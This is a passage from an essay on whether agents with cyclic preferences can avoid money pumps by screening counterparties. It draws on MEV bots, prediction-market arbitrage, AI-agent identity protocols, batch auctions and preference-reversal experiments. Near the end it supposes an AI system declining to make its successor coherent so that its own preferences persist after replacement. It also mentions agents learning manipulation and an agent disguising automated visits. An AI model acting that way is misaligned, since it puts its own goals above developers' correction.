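Moving to private channels seems to have worked well, though not perfectly. Mancino and Rezzoli's counts for November and December 2024 imply that bots attacked about one in 30 public swaps and one in 2,800 private ones. The comparison may overstate how well private channels protect traders if professionals, who are harder to attack, use them more. By March 2026, about 85% of trades on these markets and 95% of the money went through private channels, according to *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*.

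Private channels have to decide who may see an order. Some let bots bid for the chance to trade just after it, which needn't hurt the customer, and give the customer part of the proceeds. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, describe how they guard against sandwich attacks:

- MEV-Share lets customers choose how much of an order bots can see.
- MEVBlocker mixes in fake orders and hides the worst price a customer will accept.
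- Blink shows full details, but only to traders it has approved.

In effect, these services screen bots for their customers. Heimbach and colleagues found that attackers could still sometimes learn enough from such auctions to sandwich a private order.

A three-year count, to June 2026, covered attacks on orders that were supposed to be protected. On Ethereum, seven specialised bots made 30,607 attacks and kept about $255,000, or roughly $8 an attack. On Solana, a rival network, 8,631 bots made 28 million attacks and kept $345 million. The count found no attacks on Arbitrum or Monad, but those networks protect orders in much the same way as networks that bots did attack, so the absence of attacks may mean only that nobody has tried yet.

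Some attacks on Base, another of the networks, didn't require seeing the order. The victims traded so predictably that a bot could anticipate their next order from their earlier trades, so a private channel doesn't protect such traders.

Solana's experience also casts doubt on blacklists. A banned attacker may return under another name. Blockworks' *Solana sandwich attacks ‘way down’* reports that Max Resnick of Anza, a company that develops Solana's software, credits a fall in attacks to better code that shows each order to fewer of the network's computers. Heimbach and colleagues found that from 2025 victims were increasingly concentrated among users of particular applications, which suggests that orders were now leaking from those applications.

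### How much screening a slow trader needs

Many cryptocurrency customers trade with a pool, a program that holds two currencies and sets a price from the amount of each. A pool open to everyone must fill any order that meets its terms, so it can't screen. On Ethereum, its price can stay unchanged for about twelve seconds, long enough for a bot to see a newer price elsewhere.

Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, worked out how much screening would make up for such a delay. A dealer's losses depend on how far the price moves before the dealer can change its quote, and on how many well-informed traders get through. A dealer who updates every twelve seconds can therefore match one who updates every second and accepts everyone only by screening out at least this share of informed orders:

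1 − (expected price move in 1 second ÷ expected price move in 12 seconds)

If price changes followed a bell curve, the expected move would grow with the square root of time, and the share the slower dealer would have to screen out would be 1 − √(1/12), or about 71%. But real prices often stay still and then jump. Using prices from June to August 2026, Adadurov and colleagues found that the share would have to be at least 84.5%.

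Few screens are that good, so updating prices sooner may be the easier defence. It works without identifying anyone, because a bot gains little from a price that is only slightly out of date.

### Arbitrage on prediction markets

On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, customers trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose a Yes contract costs 45 cents and a No contract on the same question costs 50 cents. Someone who buys both pays 95 cents for a certain $1.

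This is a Dutch book against the market, but both sellers may have coherent beliefs. One thinks the event has a 40% chance and the other thinks it has a 60% chance. Like Rabinowicz's married couple, they are exploitable together although neither has a fault, and neither expects to lose.

Estimates of how much arbitrageurs earn this way differ widely. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates their profits on Polymarket at $39.6 million in the year to April 2025. One account made $2 million from 4,049 trades, or about $500 a trade. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) estimates $291,424 for the same year.

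The two studies counted different things. Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases made within about an hour and allowed a trader to leave out unlikely outcomes, so their total may include some profits that carried risk. Gebele and colleagues counted only trades that left clear evidence of arbitrage, such as buying a set of contracts and converting it into cash and other contracts within about ten seconds. They also excluded gaps between Yes and No on a single question, because both use the same list of orders and apparent gaps may be errors in the data.

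Profits per trade seem to be shrinking. Gebele and colleagues found that the median profit on a conversion was about $1 up to July 2024, 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. Competition would explain this, although the mix of markets also changed. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) reports only seven usable gaps within individual markets in 75 million snapshots of basketball markets. The median gap lasted 3.6 seconds, about the time between snapshots, so the study would have missed most shorter ones.

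Cheng and colleagues found another 290 gaps between related markets, such as whether a team would win and whether it would win by a certain margin. In about three-quarters of these, a trader could buy only about 15 contracts on average before the gap closed.

Arbitrageurs can also be exploited. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) reports that some traders target arbitrage bots by agreeing to a trade and then cancelling it before it settles. A bot that appeared to have bought both Yes and No could be left with only one.

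Ordinary customers lose far more to skilled traders than these small gaps suggest. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports that in Kalshi's 2024 election markets, customers with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of volume and had the highest returns of any group, while those who traded only once had the lowest. Part of that difference probably reflects a single election result, because single-trade customers put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost.

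The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) says that most customers end up competing against professionals. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* says that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts took 91% of the profits from bets on the November 2026 midterm elections, about $23 million.

The market matches orders automatically, so a customer can't refuse to trade with a professional. They can only bet less or leave. Customers lose little to price gaps, but they can lose a great deal to professionals who judge the odds better, and competition among arbitrage bots doesn't reduce that loss.

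### What this implies for preference cycles

These bots profited from speed, from seeing orders in advance or from inconsistent prices, not from cyclic preferences. Buying at an outdated price helps to correct it, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences is willing to make the next swap as soon as it has finished the last one.

Speed therefore matters more for such an agent. When competition cut the watch dealers' mark-up to 10 cents, the owner needed 3,000 swaps to lose $300. That would take more than eight years at one swap a day, but only 50 minutes for an AI agent that traded digital goods once a second.

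The agent can slow this down without recognising exploiters by limiting how often it trades overall. If it made no more than ten swaps a day, it could lose at most $1 a day. Unlike a limit on each counterparty, an overall limit works even if exploiters change their names. The agent would miss some good trades, which is a small loss for someone who buys furniture and a large one for a dealer.

### Identity checks for AI agents

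Exploiters in these markets are often few. Six firms won most of the London races, and one bot carried out about two-thirds of the private attacks that Mancino and Rezzoli found. But even if traders couldn't change their names, banning the six fastest firms would just let the seventh-fastest win the races. Knowing who the exploiters are helps most when nobody else can easily take their place, for example because only the exploiters know the victim's habits.

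Companies have begun to build identity checks for shopping agents. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An agent attaches a digital signature to its requests, and the shop checks the signature to see whose agent it is. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced a month earlier, adds signed records of what the customer has authorised the agent to buy. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for Ethereum in 2025, would give agents public identities and let others leave feedback about them.

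| Tool | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | Someone posing as a known company's agent | Bad offers from a trader who uses its real name |
| Signed purchase authority | An agent that spends more than its owner allowed | A series of poor purchases, each within the limit |
| Public feedback | A trader who cheats many customers and keeps its name | Fake reviews, and harm that no single customer notices |
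| List of approved traders | Strangers and newly invented names | An approved trader who misuses what it sees |

The dean would pass an identity check easily, because the recruit already knows who the dean is. The three watch dealers would deserve their good reviews. Identity checks and reviews are better at catching impostors and cheats than at catching someone who offers an agent exactly what it wants.

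Signatures of this kind also help shops screen buyers more than they help buyers screen shops. That matters in disputes such as Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which can shop for a customer. Amazon complained that Comet disguised its automated visits as those of a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

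A shop has good reason to want to know which visitors are programs, since a faulty or hostile agent could misuse a customer's account. But barring outside agents also makes it harder for customers to use software that compares the shop's prices with its rivals'. Platform screening protects customers only as far as the platform's interests match theirs. Hadfield and Koh treat it as an open question what legal rules would give AI agents reason to behave well.

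### Market rules that reduce the need to screen

A market can also make exploitation less profitable, whoever the traders are. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects all orders that arrive within a short interval and executes them together at one price, so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage.

Suppose a dealer offers a share at £10.00 and news raises its value to £10.02. On an ordinary exchange, the fastest trader buys it for £10.00 and gains 2p. In a batch auction, several traders who have seen the news bid against each other for the share. Their bids push the price up to about £10.02, so the dealer loses almost nothing and doesn't need to know who they are.

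According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), prices go out of date if the interval between auctions is too long, and traders still compete partly on speed if it is too short. Several European exchanges run such auctions alongside ordinary trading. The American exchange IEX instead delays every incoming order by 350 millionths of a second.

Markets could also sell the right to go first, which *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies on blockchains. Traders then spend money on bids instead of faster equipment. A dealer with an outdated price could still lose unless the market passed some of the proceeds on to dealers.

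Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that such rules matter as much as the design of the agents. If a market rewards racing or manipulation, agents that learn from experience may adopt these behaviours even if nobody intended them to. They don't test this argument experimentally, but the London races fit it well, since the rewards came from the way the exchange handled orders. They also accept that batch auctions have a drawback, because prices no longer adjust continuously.

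Batch auctions protect slow traders from fast ones who have seen the same news. They do much less against someone who knows something nobody else knows, because no rival will bid the price up to the right level. A customer on a prediction market would still lose to a professional who judged the odds better.

A single price for everyone prevents a seller from charging an agent with cyclic preferences more than other customers, and the wait between auctions slows the agent's swaps. If the agent had to finish each swap before starting the next, auctions held once a minute would limit it to 1,440 swaps a day. At a loss of 10 cents per swap, it could still lose $144 a day.

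## Whether an agent that screens still has reason to become coherent

An agent with coherent preferences would not need trading limits or new market rules to protect it from money pumps. Omohundro expected AI systems to make themselves coherent without waiting to be exploited. Competition in markets, like competition between species, creates pressure to fix only the faults that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving system would also have a reason to repair faults that nobody had exploited yet.

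An agent that screens its counterparties has a reply:

1. It can avoid most exploiters cheaply.
2. It therefore expects to lose little to money pumps.
3. Changing its preferences would also cost something.
4. So it has little practical reason to change them.

Gustafsson would say that cyclic preferences are irrational however rare exploiters are, but the reply is about what the agent gains by changing.

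### What coherence adds to a good screen

The earlier warning-sign example gives a rough idea of that gain. An ordinary trade earned the agent 1, an exploiter took 3, and the sign appeared for 90% of exploiters and 5% of ordinary traders. Suppose every exploiter relies on a money pump, so an agent with coherent preferences can deal with everyone and lose nothing. The table compares the two agents over 10,000 offers.

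| Share of offers from exploiters | Best result with cyclic preferences | Result with coherent preferences | Gain from becoming coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +9,600 (accept everything) | +9,900 | 300 |
| 10% | +8,250 (refuse flagged offers) | +9,000 | 750 |
| 30% | +5,750 (refuse flagged offers) | +7,000 | 1,250 |
| 80% | 0 (refuse everything) | +2,000 | 2,000 |

Screening never completely removes the gain from becoming coherent, because the agent either misses some exploiters or turns away some ordinary traders. In the second row, 450 of the 750 comes from turning away ordinary traders. Whether 750 is worth having depends on how fast offers arrive. A person who gets ten offers a year would take 1,000 years to gain that much, while a program that gets ten a second would take 17 minutes.

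But few exploiters rely on money pumps. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales points out that fraudsters use false information, some employers use economic power, and investors profit from understanding the market better than others do. Coherent preferences don't prevent any of this, and an exploiter who finds that a pump doesn't work can try something else. If half the exploiters in the second row were fraudsters who showed the same warning sign, an agent with coherent preferences would still have to refuse flagged offers. It would end up with 8,400, only 150 more than the agent with cyclic preferences.

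It is also unclear who would pump a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. It might meet capable exploiters in financial markets or negotiations, but it could be careful there without changing the rest of its preferences. The answer may depend on whether other AI systems are equally capable. Bales notes that an adversary with access to a system's source code might be able to exploit it in ways that humans are unlikely to exploit each other.

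### When the risk of loss changes an agent

A reason to become coherent has an effect only if the agent can act on it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists four conditions that roughly have to hold before the risk of loss changes an agent's preferences. Screening makes three of them less likely to hold.

| Condition | Effect of screening |
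|---|---|
| The agent can detect the fault | It sees fewer of the losing trades that would reveal the fault |
| The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the fault a priority | The chance is smaller |
| The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become coherent | It may improve its screen instead |
| The agent can alter its own preferences | None |

AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

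Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes two routes to coherence that don't require the agent to change itself: developers may build more coherent systems, or coherent systems may outcompete the rest. In her example, an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but their AI system then buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system's preferences may be consistent, but the owner has lost money by their own standards and has a reason to change the system.

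This weakens the screening reply for commercial AI agents. A shopping agent might be content to keep its preferences and avoid traders it suspects, but its owner pays for any losses and its developer can retrain it. The developer may also find a fault by testing private copies, even if screening has kept the agent from losing money.

### Screening needs a measure of loss

To screen for exploiters, an agent has to recognise a loss. By Omohundro's definition, an exploited system gives up resources and gets nothing it values in return. The recruit's preferences conflict on whether this has happened to them. They start with contract A and pay $20 for each of three swaps, first to C, then to B, then back to A. They prefer each new position to the last, even after paying, but they end with the contract they started with and $60 less.

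AI Impacts mentions this possibility in the third condition. An agent might notice that it is losing money and infer that this is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that are each good.

That conclusion doesn't follow if the recruit always prefers a contract with more money to the same contract with less, because A with $60 less is then worse than A. The recruit can therefore detect a completed circle, but still can't tell whether C is worth $20. A direct comparison with A suggests that it is, while a comparison through B suggests that it isn't, because the recruit prefers A to B and B to C. To apply the decision rule for suspicious offers, the recruit needs a figure for the usual gain from a trade, and the recruit's preferences don't provide one.

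The recruit could measure everything by first-year pay. Swapping A for C would then gain $980 after the fee, and each of the other two swaps would lose $520. The recruit would accept that first swap, refuse the others and keep C. This works, but someone with coherent preferences who cared only about pay would do the same. The recruit has gained a complete measure of loss by ignoring academic rank, one of the two things they cared about.

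The owner of the three watches has a similar problem. The watches have the same wholesale price, so by that measure every swap loses the $1 mark-up. Refusing all such losses would rule out every swap, so an owner who allowed some would need another way to decide which.

An agent can therefore screen with a partial measure, which misses some losses, or with a complete one, which has to consistently rank everything it covers. If the agent always follows the complete measure, its choices among those things are already coherent.

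### Cycles that waste resources without an exploiter

Some losses involve no counterparty for the agent to refuse. In Omohundro's example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They keep travelling from one city to the next, using up time and fuel without getting anywhere they want to stay.

Grace describes a shopping agent that makes a similar mistake with an ordinary business. It agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The gym didn't need any special knowledge of the agent, since it could offer the same upgrade and discount to everyone.

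These cases give the agent a reason to change that screening can't remove. But Bales argues that they justify protection only against sequences of choices that come up naturally. The traveller has to settle which city to live in but needn't check their preferences over every other group of three cities. An adversary might search for any fault, however unusual, so the threat of adversaries is the better argument for complete coherence, but screening is aimed at that threat. An agent that fixed the preference cycles that affect its everyday choices and screened for exploiters might get most of the benefit of coherence while keeping many unusual cycles.

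### The price of changing preferences

The recruit has to give something up to become coherent. For instance, they could break the circle by no longer preferring C to A, but they would then turn down the higher salary they now want.

Bales applies this to an AI system with cyclic preferences that is designing its successor. To be coherent, the successor must lack at least one of the preferences in the cycle. Suppose the older system prefers C to A and the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, although the older system would have paid to swap A for C. If the older system cares about what happens after it is replaced, it has a reason not to make its successor coherent.

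Coherence can also take a lot of computation. An agent that may or may not own each of 30 goods has more than a billion possible collections to compare. It could give each good a price and add the prices up, which needs only 30 numbers and guarantees a consistent ranking. But that method can't represent that a left shoe is worth little without the right one. Bales makes the general point that maximising expected utility is manageable if an agent describes the world coarsely, but that the agent then misses some of the world's complexity. Developers could instead put the same effort into teaching the system about financial markets, for example, which might protect it from more losses.

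Coherence may be harder for more intelligent systems to achieve. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms, possibly because a creature that notices more distinctions has more preferences that can conflict.

Some successful organisations make decisions in a way that can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose that on a company's three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have a consistent ranking, but the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Bales observes that boards keep using majority votes despite fierce competition, presumably because exploitation is rare or the votes have other benefits. A board can also refuse to reopen a question it has settled, which is much like refusing to deal with a trader who keeps coming back.

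Grace makes a similar point about people. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, they still violate the axioms in the Allais paradox, a well-known set of choices between gambles. She adds that this is weak evidence about AI, because the pressure towards coherence also depends on how difficult it is to reform, and computers have quickly done other things that took humans that long.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to money pumps plausibly outweigh the benefits, so advanced AI systems probably won't be fully coherent. He still expects some pressure towards coherence, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. His argument is much stronger against complete coherence than against small repairs. Three questions are enough to find the recruit's cycle, and changing one preference ends it. A system that could edit its own preferences might remove thousands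 of simple cycles this way before the drawbacks became important.

### Whether a careful agent only looks coherent

If the recruit refuses every swap and keeps contract A for life, an observer who saw only this would probably conclude that the recruit likes A best.

If we can describe an agent's goals however we like, observed behaviour can never rule out coherence. Bales gives the example of someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. We could say they value bananas most at the first swap, carrots most at the second and apples most at the third, and so got what they wanted each time. This might be true. Grace mentions travellers who pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home, without feeling that the airline has money-pumped them.

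Grace argues that the agent's actual preferences are what matter, and compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second probably will once the couple agrees. Similarly, a recruit who avoids the dean because of a rule may behave differently as soon as the rule doesn't apply. If the university let staff change contracts for free on a website, the recruit might change repeatedly.

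An agent could therefore be coherent in markets and nowhere else. Bales considers an AI system that acts as if it were maximising expected utility only where it is most likely to meet an exploiter. Since it would live among humans, that might cover most of its dealings with them. People couldn't then make money from its faults, but they also couldn't assume that it was equally consistent when planning its own work or dealing with an unfamiliar situation.

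Money gives the agent some reason to extend its caution to more of its preferences. In an example from AI Impacts, someone has cyclic preferences among apples, pears and quinces. If all three are for sale, any money they lose in a circle of swaps is money they can't spend on fruit. The more things an agent can buy and sell, the more of its preferences can lead it to lose money it could have spent on other things it wants. A cycle among things that nobody can offer it, such as three possible histories of the universe, costs it no money.

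### Experiments that pumped people

Economists have tested whether being money-pumped makes people more consistent, and whether any improvement carries over to other decisions. *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) is an early paper on both of the subjects in its title. A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they rejected.

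The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered this pattern. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student considers two bets:

- Bet A gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise loses 150.
- Bet B gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise loses 100.

Bets A and B are both worth about 385 points on average. The student chose B every time, but his latest prices were 550 points for A and 400 for B. Lichtenstein talked him through a money pump. He would buy A from her for 550, swap it for B, and sell B back to her for 401, leaving him with no bet and 149 fewer points.

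He saw the problem immediately, but he didn't know how to fix it. To be consistent, he would have had to price A below 400, and he didn't think that was its real value to him. He also wouldn't have been happier playing A. He said he might change something if he had more time to think.

Many people give answers like his. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reports that in one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with imaginary winnings, people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one in 42.5% of responses. Only 3.1% showed the opposite inconsistency. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding, but found that the inconsistency was more common with real money. When people chose the safer bet, their prices conflicted with that choice 56% of the time if they received a fixed payment, and 70% of the time if they played or sold the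 bets for real.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put people through a circle of trades that lost them money whenever their choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report that people who repeated the same tasks quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and that they also did so with new pairs of bets.

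Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson also carried over to hypothetical gambles, including gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly put lower prices on the riskier bets. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, people who only heard made-up examples of money pumps learned much the same lesson. Both real and hypothetical pumping also tended to lower the prices people put on other long-shot gambles.

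People in Chu and Chu's experiment changed their stated prices and carried the new habit into other choices. But they could not refuse the losing trades, as an agent that screens must be able to, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would rather have stopped trading.

Loomes and colleagues suspect that people outside the laboratory mostly avoid money pumps by refusing to trade. Obvious pumps are rare except in confidence tricks, which people probably avoid more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, than by making their preferences consistent.

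People may also learn less from ordinary markets than they did from the experiments. Loomes and colleagues consider the idea that people correct only the mistakes that cost them money. Suppose a bidder values a mug at $5 but bids $8 in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the second-highest bid is $7, the bidder overpays by $2 and may bid less next time. If somebody else bids $9, the first bidder loses nothing and has no reason to change. A good screen likewise prevents the loss that would have shown the agent its mistake.

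In one experiment, people traded repeatedly but nobody money-pumped them. The gap between what they would pay for a bet and what they would sell it for shrank with practice, but preference reversals did not decline. The abstract of a field experiment with more than 800 people, quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2009), is more positive about markets, describing the market as a "catalyst" for consistent preferences. Market experience may therefore correct some inconsistencies and leave others alone.

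None of this directly shows how people respond when they discover a preference cycle. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) concluded that violations of Transitivity can't adequately explain preference reversals, and that the main cause is people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large prize. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) found that when people played for real money, their answers generally fitted stable preferences combined with random mistakes. On either account, someone can become consistent by correcting a price, but the recruit has no wrong price to correct and has to give up a preference.

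The experiments offer some support for Omohundro's expectation that an AI system would also repair faults that exploiters had not yet found, since people applied what they had learned to bets that nobody could pump. But those bets closely resembled the ones that had cost them money, and Bales notes that a trained system may likewise be most coherent in situations similar to its training.

Developers also decide whether a system in training may refuse a trade. If it can't, as in Chu and Chu's experiment, it can avoid losses only by giving consistent answers, but a system that can refuse may learn to recognise the exploiter and keep its cyclic preferences. A developer who wants the preferences themselves to be coherent would therefore need to train or test the system on money pumps it can't refuse.
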